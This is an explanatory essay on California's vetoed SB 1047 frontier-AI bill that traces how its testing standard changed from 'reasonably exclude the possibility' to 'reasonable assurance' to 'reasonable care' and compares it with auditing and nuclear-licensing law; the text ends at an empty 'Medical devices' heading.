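# SB 1047's change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

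## What SB 1047 was and whom it covered

SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required a company to write a safety plan before training such a model, test the trained model for its ability to help cause mass deaths or enormous damage, and keep it off the market if the risk was unreasonable. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

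Legislators changed how much the tests had to achieve. The earliest drafts of the bill called for tests good enough to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a dangerous capability. Later drafts used the phrase "reasonable assurance", which legislators replaced with "reasonable care" in August.

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are outside groups that back it and usually help draft it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, lists three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The first is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The opponents at that stage were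 the Chamber of Progress (a technology trade group) and a coalition of industry associations. By June, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had joined them.

### Models and developers

The bill applied to "covered models", defined mainly by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In the final text, a model was covered if both its training took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing would have cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis written for a hearing on 18 June, put 10^26 at roughly ten times the compute of any model then in existence. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), also placed the threshold above existing models and expected the next generation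 to cross it.

The bill's scope was wider at first. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the February draft, had no dollar threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any model that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Because training methods improve, a small company might in a few years have built a model that strong for far less money and been covered. The $100 million condition, which was in the bill by 5 June, prevented this. Under the final text, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

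The final text defined a developer as whoever carried out the initial training of a covered model. A business that only built a product on someone else's model was not a developer. Morgan Lewis noted that the bill applied to developers offering their services in California, wherever they were headquartered. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had separate duties, mainly to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model and to ask whether they intended to do so. The bill set the threshold for such a cluster at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A training run at that rate would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

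Fine-tuning complicated the question of who was responsible. It means training an existing model further on new data, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical records, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing requests. Under the final text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the duties stayed with the original developer, who had to consider the risks of both the model and its "covered model derivatives", which were unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that others had modified.

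The Assembly committee's staff doubted that a developer could take on this much responsibility. The threshold was nearly a third of the compute needed to train a covered model, so the original developer would be responsible for a great deal of retraining by others. According to a leaked specification, which the staff warned might not be entirely reliable, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The staff compared this with OpenAI's guidance to customers, which suggested that behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens, one part in 65 million of the training data. The comparison shows how little effort it takes to turn a tested model into one that its developer has never tested. It doesn't directly measure the effort needed to give a model a new ability to design a weapon, which is a much bigger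 step than changing its behaviour.

Read literally, the passed text still counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude nearly all fine-tuning. This looks like a drafting error. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August version, treats any modified version of a covered model as a derivative, and the protocol had to explain how testing dealt with later modifications of every kind.

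### Critical harm

The tests were to cover four kinds of catastrophe, which the bill called critical harms. The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties. The second was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where the model either carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it. The third was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The fourth was any other grave harm of comparable severity. The list did not include biased hiring software or deepfakes, which other California bills addressed that year.

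The bill covered harms that a model caused itself and harms that it "materially enabled" someone else to cause, so its drafters had to decide how to treat information that a person could find anyway. Until June, the drafts covered only models with a "hazardous capability", meaning an ability to enable one of the listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. The Assembly committee's staff thought this test excluded too much. They wrote that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The final text excluded harms that come from information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. It also excluded harms involving a model combined with other software if the model made no material contribution.

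This means a dangerous-looking answer in a test proves little on its own. A tester who gets a model to explain how a pathogen spreads also has to ask whether a library would have been just as useful.

### The plan and the tests

Most of the developer's duties involved a document called the safety and security protocol, its own written plan for managing a model's risks over the model's whole life. The developer had to have the protocol in place before training began. The protocol set out the developer's protections, the tests it would run, the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and the procedure for changing the plan. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. Under the final text, the developer also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance, review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy,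 and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

Before releasing a trained model, or using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The developer also had to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and then put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

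Every version of the bill let developers choose their own testing methods and specified only what those methods had to achieve, so a few words in the protocol's testing clause mattered a great deal. Developers also had to describe suitable tests before training a model, when they could not yet know what it would be able to do.

Developers also had to account for post-training modifications in their tests. The term, broader than fine-tuning, covered anything that changes what a finished model can do, including giving it tools such as a web browser, connecting it to new data, building it into other software, or removing its safeguards. A model that seems harmless in a chat window may do much more when someone lets it run code, so developers had to consider both the model they tested and how others might later modify it.

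The Assembly committee's staff called the requirements "not onerous" and wrote that the risk assessments broadly matched procedures the developers already claimed to implement. But the committee supported the bill, and its staff's judgment doesn't settle whether those procedures could meet a legal standard that a court might enforce.

### Enforcement

The state Attorney General would have enforced the act through civil suits. For a violation that caused death, bodily harm, or harm to or theft of property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. A developer who broke the testing rules without causing harm or an imminent threat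 would have faced no such penalty, but a court could still issue an injunction. *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, gives the example of an order to fix an egregious vulnerability before selling the model any further.

Early drafts had these limits the other way round. The February text allowed injunctions only in response to harm or imminent danger and put no such condition on civil penalties. It would also have created a new office, the Frontier Model Division, to issue safety guidance and receive developers' certifications. By August the bill had dropped the division and given some of its work to the Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Developers were to send their compliance statements to the Attorney General.

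### Twelve texts and three wordings

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a legislative tracking page, lists twelve printed versions of the bill: the original, ten amended versions, and the enrolled copy of 3 September, which went to the governor. The right-hand column below gives the standard each version applied to the tests.

| Date (2024) | Stage | Standard for the tests |
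|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced in the Senate | "reasonably exclude the possibility" |
| 20 March | Amended in the Senate | "reasonably exclude the possibility" |
| 8 April | Amended in the Senate | "reasonably exclude the possibility" |
| 16 April | Amended in the Senate | "reasonably exclude the possibility" |
| 30 April | Amended in the Senate | probably "reasonably exclude the possibility" |
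| 16 May | Amended in the Senate | probably "reasonably exclude the possibility" |
| 5 June | Amended in the Assembly | "reasonable assurance" |
| 20 June | Amended in the Assembly | "reasonable assurance" |
| 3 July | Amended in the Assembly | "reasonable assurance" |
| 19 August | Amended in the Assembly | "reasonable care" |
| 22 August | Amended in the Assembly | "reasonable care" |
| 29 September | Vetoed | "reasonable care" |

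The two rows marked "probably" have weaker evidence than the others. The text that the California Legislature printed on 16 April has the old wording, and the Assembly committee's analysis shows the new wording in the text of 5 June. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) quotes the bill that the Senate passed on 21 May as still containing "reasonably exclude", which would date the switch to 5 June unless the quotation comes from an older draft. The August change is better documented. The bill's campaign announced it in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and it entered the printed text four days later.

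The first two wordings, "reasonably exclude" and "reasonable assurance," set standards for what the tests must show about the model. The third, "reasonable care," sets a standard for how the developer must behave when it tests. For a new bridge, a rule of the first kind would require load tests to show that the bridge will hold forty tonnes, while a rule of the second kind would require the engineer to test it as a competent engineer would.

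One set of tests will often satisfy both rules, but a developer can meet one and fail the other. Suppose a developer hires the best outside experts, runs every test known to the field, and gets ambiguous answers about whether its model could help a novice build a weapon. It has fallen short of a standard for results, because diligence does not make up for missing evidence, but under a standard for conduct it may have done everything the testing clause required. A developer could also be careless, reusing last year's tests without thought, and still happen to get strong evidence that a weak model is harmless.

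A standard for results can require less than proof. Under the June text, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", and the word "reasonably" also softened the first wording. No version used only one kind of standard. In the February draft, the tests had to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, while the protocol as a whole had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would produce no such model or that its safeguards would prevent the harm. The August text kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban depended on how dangerous the model was, so it applied even if the developer had tested the model carefully.

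## From excluding danger to reasonable assurance, February to July 2024

The February draft required every safety and security protocol to name specific tests and the results that would be good enough. In the California Legislature's printed text, results were good enough if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or "may come close to possessing" one, after the developer allowed a "reasonable margin for safety" and considered post-training modifications.

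The definition of hazardous capability included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring them out, so a developer could not meet this standard by testing the model only in the form it planned to sell. If a model refused every request for help with a nerve agent, the developer would still have had to consider what chemists could get from it after removing the refusals and training it further on chemistry papers. Even after such changes, the model had to fall short of being dangerous by some margin.

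It is hard to show that a model is not dangerous. One successful demonstration is enough to show that it is, but even after a hundred failed attempts, a more skilled team might succeed. The word "reasonably" in the February text put some limit on how far a developer had to look for danger, but the text did not define the word.

The bill's supporters saw difficulties too. The Future of Life Institute wrote in a letter that the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted the letter in their analysis for the 2 April hearing. A tester can check whether a model can break into a replica of a power company's control system, but estimating the cost of the blackout that might follow takes different expertise. The institute wanted to drop the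 dollar figure, but legislators kept it.

The protocol as a whole had to meet only the looser standard of "reasonable assurance", and good enough safeguards could meet that standard even for a model with a hazardous capability. The stricter standard for the tests was used to identify the models that needed no safeguards.

Another provision tied the standard to what the field already knew. A finding that a model was safe was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its testing. A weakness counted as foreseeable if the Frontier Model Division, the federal AI Safety Institute or another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. The clause did not require the other developer to have published its discovery, so, read literally, it could have held a company responsible for missing a flaw that only a rival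 knew about. The draft partly addressed this by having the division set up confidential forums where developers could share their practices without breaking antitrust law.

The division would also have proposed jury instructions for lawsuits brought by people a model had injured. In drafting them, it would have had to consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar companies, and whether the developer had measured the risks carefully "insofar as reasonably possible given the state of the art". These criteria are very close to the reasonable care standard in the August text. They were in the bill from the start, but applied only to the jury instructions.

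By 16 April, the California Legislature had printed three amended versions of the bill without changing the "reasonably exclude" standard. The April text added a requirement that developers describe how their testing addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to modify a model, or to build another covered model, in a way that produced hazardous capabilities.

### The limited duty exemption

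A model that met the testing standard was exempt from most of the bill's duties. The February draft called the finding that a model met the standard a "positive safety determination", and the April draft renamed it the "limited duty exemption".

1. Before training, the developer could compare the model it planned with one that already existed. The planned model qualified if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general capability, than a suitable model for comparison. That could be a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or a covered model that already had the exemption.
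2. In making this comparison, the developer had to follow "covered guidance". The term meant relevant guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal standards agency), as well as industry best practices.
3. The developer then sent the division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, stating the basis for its finding.
4. A developer without an exemption could still train its model, but it first needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down, and a safety and security protocol.
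5. When training ended, that developer ran the tests in its protocol. If the results met the "reasonably exclude" standard, it could claim the exemption then, and had to certify its methods and results.
6. If the results fell short, the developer could still release the model with safeguards, provided that no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

No official had to approve the finding. A developer who claimed the exemption after training could submit the certificate up to 30 days after releasing the model.

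The comparison in the first step let a developer make a claim about a model it had not yet built. *thoughts on sb 1047*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes the design as reasonable. Once a company had an exemption at some level of capability, others training weaker models could rely on its work, so only companies building the most powerful models would have to make the case from scratch. The drawback is that if the first company had missed a dangerous ability, every developer that used its model for comparison would have repeated the error without running its own tests.

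The comparison also depended on benchmarks, which measure general ability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quote Wiener's office as explaining that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, while its performance on any one task is less predictable. A developer could therefore forecast with some confidence that its model would score below another overall, but with much less confidence that it would also be worse at a particular dangerous task, such as planning the synthesis of a toxin. This difference in predictability may be why legislators added the condition about general capability, which the February text lacked, but that condition did not test for the dangerous task either.

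The penalty for perjury applied to dishonest certificates, because perjury requires a statement that the person knows to be false. By 20 March the bill also treated a developer that made a good-faith error about its exemption as compliant, if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the full set of duties. Because the deadline ran from the end of training, the clause did not protect a developer that discovered its mistake a year after release.

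### The catch-22

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to judging a model before training. It argued that a developer can't know whether a model is safe without testing it, and can't test it without training it first. Yet under the bill, the coalition claimed, the developer could not train the model until it had found the model to be safe. The coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models.

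The Senate committee's staff rejected the argument as a misreading of the bill. A developer had to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination. The staff thought the answer would usually be no, because these models were so powerful and so little about them was certain in advance. In that case, the developer would put the required precautions in place and start training.

The staff's reading was more accurate. The bill did not require developers "to make a positive safety determination before initiating training", as CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news report on the committee vote, claimed. The report also called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible". Another clause was closer to what the Chamber feared. It barred a developer without a determination from training a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use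 its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. This also required a judgment about a model that did not yet exist. But the developer could reduce the risk through its own precautions, such as keeping the model's weights on a well-protected server, without first proving that the model would be harmless.

To show that the bill's duties were realistic, the staff pointed to what companies had already promised. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had voluntarily committed to the White House to do internal and external security testing before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a US Senate subcommittee that his company spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. These are good reasons to think that developers could carry out tests, but much weaker reasons to think that the tests could exclude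 a hazardous capability, which neither the companies nor Altman had promised.

The staff were more sympathetic to the complaint that the bill was vague. The coalition objected that nobody knew which "industry best practices" a developer would have to follow, and wanted legislators to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its work. Wiener replied that the definition was deliberately open-ended because nobody could yet specify all the appropriate guidelines. The staff accepted this but still wanted "concrete benchmarks and standards" that developers could follow and prosecutors could enforce. They noted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, but appeared in so many of the bill's definitions that people might struggle to interpret them. They also suggested outside audits, as the Future of Life Institute had recommended.

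The committee passed the bill by nine votes to none, according to LegiScan's page on the bill's history, *CA SB1047* (2024). Two weeks later, the text of 16 April addressed some of these criticisms. It provided that a developer "may" determine whether its model qualified for the exemption, replacing the "shall" of earlier drafts. Covered guidance no longer included practices recognised by experts in universities and nonprofits, or the standards of outside standard-setting bodies. The penalty for perjury, which already applied to certificates filed before training, now also applied to those filed after it, as the Senate staff had suggested. The tests still had to exclude the possibility of danger.

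### Reasonable assurance

Wiener changed the testing standard after the Senate passed the bill and before its first Assembly hearing. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a weekly report from a service that tracks state legislation, describes amendments he had made that week "to address concerns raised by industry groups", including replacing "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". The only amended text printed between the Senate vote on 21 May and the Assembly hearing on 18 June is dated 5 June.

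MultiState's account supports 5 June as the date of the change. It compares the new wording with "the original bill" rather than the version just before it, but it reports the change as part of that week's news, along with the $100 million threshold and a new rule on fine-tuned models.

The California Legislature's text of 5 June required the tests to provide reasonable assurance that a model "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close to possessing" one. It kept the safety margin, the allowance for post-training modifications, and the rule that counted capabilities found by experts who fine-tuned the model. Reasonable assurance was now the standard for the tests, the protocol as a whole, and the exemption.

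The definition of reasonable assurance as something less than "full certainty or practical certainty" was also in the June text, but not in the April one. Full certainty would be proof, and practical certainty is presumably the confidence people have when they drive across a bridge without thinking about whether it will hold. The definition protected developers against a court that might demand near-certainty, but it set no minimum, so a developer who was 60 percent sure and one who was 95 percent sure could both have claimed to meet it. Auditors and other regulated professions also use the term "reasonable assurance", with their own meanings.

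It is debatable how much easier this made the tests. "Reasonably exclude the possibility" already allowed for some doubt, and a lenient court might have read the two phrases the same way. Still, the new wording favoured developers. To exclude a possibility, a tester has to address every plausible route to danger, and a single route left open could defeat the claim. Assurance comes in degrees, so a tester can admit that some routes remain unexplored and argue that the evidence as a whole is strong. The old standard was also broader because the words "may come close" required developers to exclude even the possibility that a model might be nearly dangerous.

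The Chamber of Commerce saw little improvement. In its letter to the Assembly, it repeated its catch-22 argument almost word for word, replacing the old terms with "reasonable assurance" and "limited duty exemption". The new standard did not affect that argument, which was about the timing of the judgment and would apply whatever level of confidence the bill required.

The amendments also introduced a definition that was circular if read literally. Under the June version, a capability was hazardous if it made a catastrophe significantly easier to cause than it would be without access to "a covered model that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", but a model qualified for the exemption only if it had no hazardous capability. The purpose was probably to let developers treat models that already had exemptions as part of the baseline, so that a new model would count as hazardous only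 if it made a catastrophe easier to cause than those models already did.

### The Assembly committee's rewrite

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed both terms. In their analysis for 18 June, the committee's staff quoted the Chamber's catch-22 argument at length and agreed that the exemption put developers in "an impossible position". They wrote that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model before it existed.

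This was the opposite of what the Senate staff had concluded in April, and the bill had since moved in the developers' favour. Seeking the exemption was now optional, and a developer without one could still train its model. The catch-22 was therefore a less accurate description of what the bill prohibited than it had been in April. The Assembly staff had a stronger argument if their point was about evidence. A developer can't give much assurance about a model it hasn't trained, and it is odd for a legal procedure to invite that assurance under penalty of perjury.

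The Chamber's argument did not justify abolishing the exemption entirely, since developers could also claim it after training, when they had a model to test. The staff's reason for abolishing it was that the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models". Under the committee's amendments, every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess the risks.

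The Chamber won the argument, but the resulting bill was stricter. A company training a model well behind the leading ones could no longer avoid most of the duties by pointing to a stronger model that had already passed. It could still use the comparison as evidence in its own risk assessment, but it had to write the protocol, file annual certificates and pay for audits like everyone else. The clause protecting good-faith errors was removed along with the exemption.

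Developers also still had to make predictions before training. They needed a protocol that provided reasonable assurance that they would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and they had to choose the tests before training. But they no longer had to state in advance how the model would perform on those tests. The committee also replaced the rule against starting to train while an unreasonable risk remained with a requirement to take "other reasonable measures" to prevent such risks.

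The committee's staff also questioned whether an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through all the retraining below the bill's threshold, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." Their solution was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold from 2027, as people learned how much fine-tuning it takes to make a safe model unsafe. Until then, developers would still have to give that guarantee.

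The committee also changed how the bill calculated this limit. Under the 5 June text, the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of its original training compute. The committee replaced that percentage with a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 operations. This slightly increased the developer's responsibility for a model trained with 10^26 operations, because the new limit was 30 percent of that compute. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, the limit fell to 3 percent, so developers of such models would have been responsible for much less fine-tuning.

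Despite these doubts, the same staff called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because developers needed to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. The staff summarised the bill as calling for "basic risk assessments" and prohibiting the use of a model only in extreme cases. This fairly describes the work involved, but not the level of assurance that the tests had to reach. Orrick (2024), a law firm that summarised the bill on 19 July, expected it to impose "substantial compliance obligations".

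One possible explanation is that the staff did not expect anyone to enforce the testing standard strictly. They described the models' capabilities in similarly loose terms. They wrote in their analysis that it was possible but unlikely that the model behind ChatGPT would cause a critical harm, and that models above the bill's threshold might turn out to be completely harmless. They may well have regarded reasonable assurance as an ordinary professional judgment that a competent company could make, and the doubt about fine-tuning as a technical problem for the new state office to solve later.

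The committee made outside audits compulsory, so developers would not be alone in making that judgment. Earlier drafts had called for audits only "as appropriate". From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available. The senior officer who signed the company's annual certificate would also have had to describe how they had checked compliance, including what they had read and which tests supported their conclusion.

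An auditor can easily confirm that a developer ran the tests in its protocol, but judging whether those tests were sufficient is harder, because the auditor must interpret the same evidence that the developer found difficult to interpret. The bill gave the Frontier Model Division the job of accrediting auditors and issuing guidance, and the delay until 2028 would have given it some time to work out what auditors should look for.

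The committee also closed a possible loophole in the rule on releasing models. Earlier texts required a developer to "refrain from" releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The staff looked up "refrain" in a dictionary and worried that it might only require a developer to try its best, so they replaced it with a plain prohibition.

The committee approved the bill 8–0, and the committee's changes appeared in the 20 June text. A second Assembly committee passed the bill 9–1 on 2 July, and it was printed again the next day, according to LegiScan.

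### Two judgments in the July standard

In the July text, the protocol had to identify "specific tests and test results" sufficient to provide reasonable assurance that neither the model nor covered model derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Before June, the standard had applied to the model's capabilities rather than its risk.

A capability is something a model can do, and testers can look for it directly. Risk also depends on who will use the model, what they will try, how well the safeguards work and how much harm would follow. A model that can give detailed information about pathogens has a worrying capability, but may pose little risk if only a few vetted laboratories can use it. The new standard was easier to meet for a developer with strong safeguards, but it also required evidence that a capability test can't supply, such as an estimate of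 how many people might try to misuse the model.

After this change, developers no longer had to show that a model would not even "come close" to a hazardous capability, and the separate requirement for a safety margin was gone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that its amendments would "clarify and strengthen" the bill. They did so for audits and exemptions, but they made the testing clause less demanding in this respect, unless a court decided that a model with only a thin margin of safety posed an unreasonable risk.

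The standard of "reasonable assurance" of no "unreasonable risk" requires judging both how much danger is acceptable and how sure the developer has to be that the danger is below that level. These judgments are easy to confuse because the phrase uses a form of "reasonable" for each.

A made-up test shows the difference. Suppose testers ask a model to carry out an attack *n* times, the attempts are independent, and all of them fail. If the true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the probability of *n* failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 300 failures, the testers can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 1 percent, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Now suppose the highest acceptable chance is 1 in 10,000. The same 300 failures give only about 3 percent confidence that *p* is that low. To be 95 percent confident, the testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

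Whether the original 300 attempts are enough depends on the acceptable chance of success, which "unreasonable risk" determines, and the required confidence, which "reasonable assurance" determines. The bill gave a figure for neither. Real testing is also messier, because attackers don't choose their methods at random and may find one that the testers never tried. Running the same kind of test 30,000 times does little to rule out such a method.

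The two judgments also require different kinds of knowledge. Experts in testing can judge how strong the evidence is, and they may broadly agree. But they have no special authority to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of mass deaths is acceptable for the sake of a useful product. That depends on what the public gains, who bears the danger and what the alternatives are, so two people could agree completely about the test results and still disagree about whether the developer should release the model.

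The definition of reasonable assurance helped with only one of these judgments. Under it, a court was not to demand near-certainty from the tests, but it did not specify how much risk was too much.

The testing clause did have one practical advantage. The protocol had to identify in advance which test results would be sufficient, so a developer had to set its own pass mark before training began. The developer could revise the protocol later, using a procedure set out in the protocol, but had to send the new version to the Frontier Model Division within ten business days, so a company that lowered its pass mark after seeing a model's scores would have left a record with the state.

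## What reasonable assurance requires in other laws, and of AI tests

Auditors, nuclear regulators and medical-device regulators had used the phrase "reasonable assurance" for decades before California's legislators put it in the testing clause. Under the bill's definition, reasonable assurance did not require near-certainty, but the bill set no minimum level of assurance, so a developer or a judge looking for one might have turned to the older laws that used the phrase.

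### Auditing

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States. On 13 May 2024, eight days before the California Senate passed SB 1047, the board adopted *AS 1000* (PCAOB, 2024), a new statement of the auditor's basic duties. *AS 1000* requires an auditor to obtain reasonable assurance about whether a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to matter to investors. The board defines reasonable assurance as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance", and does not attach a percentage to "high".

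Auditors reach this level by reducing audit risk, which is the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts. They rarely check every transaction. If a company issued 400,000 invoices, an auditor might draw a few hundred at random and compare them with shipping records and bank statements. Because all the invoices already exist and each has a known chance of selection, the auditor can calculate what the sample implies about the rest.

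Much of the standard concerns the auditor. Auditors must be competent and independent, and they don't count as independent if a reasonable investor who knew the facts would doubt their impartiality. They may not settle for evidence that is "less than persuasive". If they can't gather enough evidence, they must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the audit.

The same standard also requires auditors to exercise "due professional care", which includes "reasonable care and diligence". The PCAOB treats this care as the way to obtain reasonable assurance. An auditor who worked diligently but found too little evidence would have met the duty of care but still could not sign a clean opinion. Auditors have to satisfy both requirements, whereas SB 1047's testing clause replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

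Auditors also face people trying to defeat their tests. A manager who steals from a company may forge the documents the auditor relies on. PCAOB's *AS 1001*, an earlier standard, gave the characteristics of fraud as one reason assurance can't be absolute. But the profession has a long record of frauds to learn from. SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the federal securities regulator, cites an estimate that organisations lose 5 percent of their revenue to fraud each year, or $4.7 trillion worldwide.

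### Nuclear licensing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes a nuclear licence conditional on "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Federal regulators have long interpreted this as requiring reasonable assurance of that protection, and the Supreme Court accepted their interpretation in a 1961 case about a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. According to FindLaw's copy of the ruling, the Atomic Energy Commission had let a company build the reactor but not operate it. To get an operating licence, the company would need a final report showing that the finished design gave reasonable assurance of public safety.

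The regulators had therefore already faced the problem behind the California Chamber of Commerce's catch-22, that nobody can fully assess something before it exists. They made a provisional judgment before construction and the full finding before operation.

The leading case on how much proof "reasonable assurance" requires is *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Excavation for a power station in Virginia had exposed a geological fault. Under the commission's rules, the main question was whether the fault was "capable". A fault was capable if it had moved near the surface within the past 35,000 years or repeatedly within the past 500,000, if instrument records linked it to noticeable earthquakes, or if it was structurally linked to another capable fault.

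The company's best evidence came from saprolite, a soft, weathered rock that had formed over and within the fault. Any movement of the fault would have damaged the saprolite, but geologists examined it under microscopes and found it undisturbed. The most cautious estimate put the saprolite's age at more than 500,000 years. Tests on minerals in the bedrock suggested that the fault had not moved for at least 200 million years.

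The station's new lake raised a separate worry, because the weight of a reservoir can set off earthquakes. Investigators studied all twelve documented cases worldwide and found that the tremors had begun within a year of filling. They compared these cases with thousands of reservoirs that had no tremors, including 28,000 in the United States. The North Anna lake had already gone three years without any.

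The court rejected an environmental group's argument that reasonable assurance meant proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for criminal convictions, noting that a rule against "undue risk" allows some risk. The licensing board had equated the phrase with "a clear preponderance of the evidence", roughly that safety must be clearly more likely than not. The court did not adopt that definition, because it thought the saprolite study would satisfy even the environmental group's standard. The ruling is therefore good authority that reasonable assurance requires less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but it gives little guidance on how much less.

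The commission also conceded in its siting rules, in a passage the court quoted, that "insufficient experience has been accumulated" to write detailed numerical standards for every factor. It kept its criteria flexible and required safeguards that reflected the uncertainty. So regulators could use the phrase "reasonable assurance" in a young field, provided they built in extra protection.

As the rules became more detailed, the finding came to depend largely on compliance with them. In *Nader v. NRC*, the D.C. Circuit (1975) accepted that the commission's published criteria for emergency cooling systems could supply the reasonable assurance the law required. The court also decided a challenge to the Maine Yankee plant that year. According to ELR's *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), a summary in a legal reporter, it held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the successor to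 the Atomic Energy Commission, did not have to make a safety finding separate from its regulations and environmental review.

One example is a dispute over the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey, where inspectors in the 1980s had found corrosion in the steel shell, about 100 feet tall, that surrounded the reactor. To renew the plant's licence for another twenty years, the NRC needed reasonable assurance that the operator's plan for ageing parts would keep the plant within its existing licensing requirements. The operator promised to measure the shell's thickness with ultrasound every four years and compare the results with a fixed minimum. NRC (2007), a licensing board decision, found that this schedule and the rest of the plan gave reasonable assurance that the shell would keep its safety margin. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the renewal in *New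 Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), saying that courts should be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes a scientific judgment.

The measurements were useful only if the minimum thickness they were compared with was right. NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2009) describes a Sandia National Laboratories study that used a different assumption about the shell's strength than the manufacturer's 1991 analysis did. Opponents cited the study to argue that the minimum was too low. The board refused to hear the challenge because the manufacturer's assumption was not new information, and the Third Circuit upheld the exclusion of a similar challenge for much the same reason. Meeting the minimum could therefore count as reasonable assurance without a new hearing on whether the minimum was right.

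Detailed rules also suit the technology they were written for. The NRC explained in 2026 that its older regulations assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. It had just completed new rules that can apply to any type of reactor.

### Medical devices

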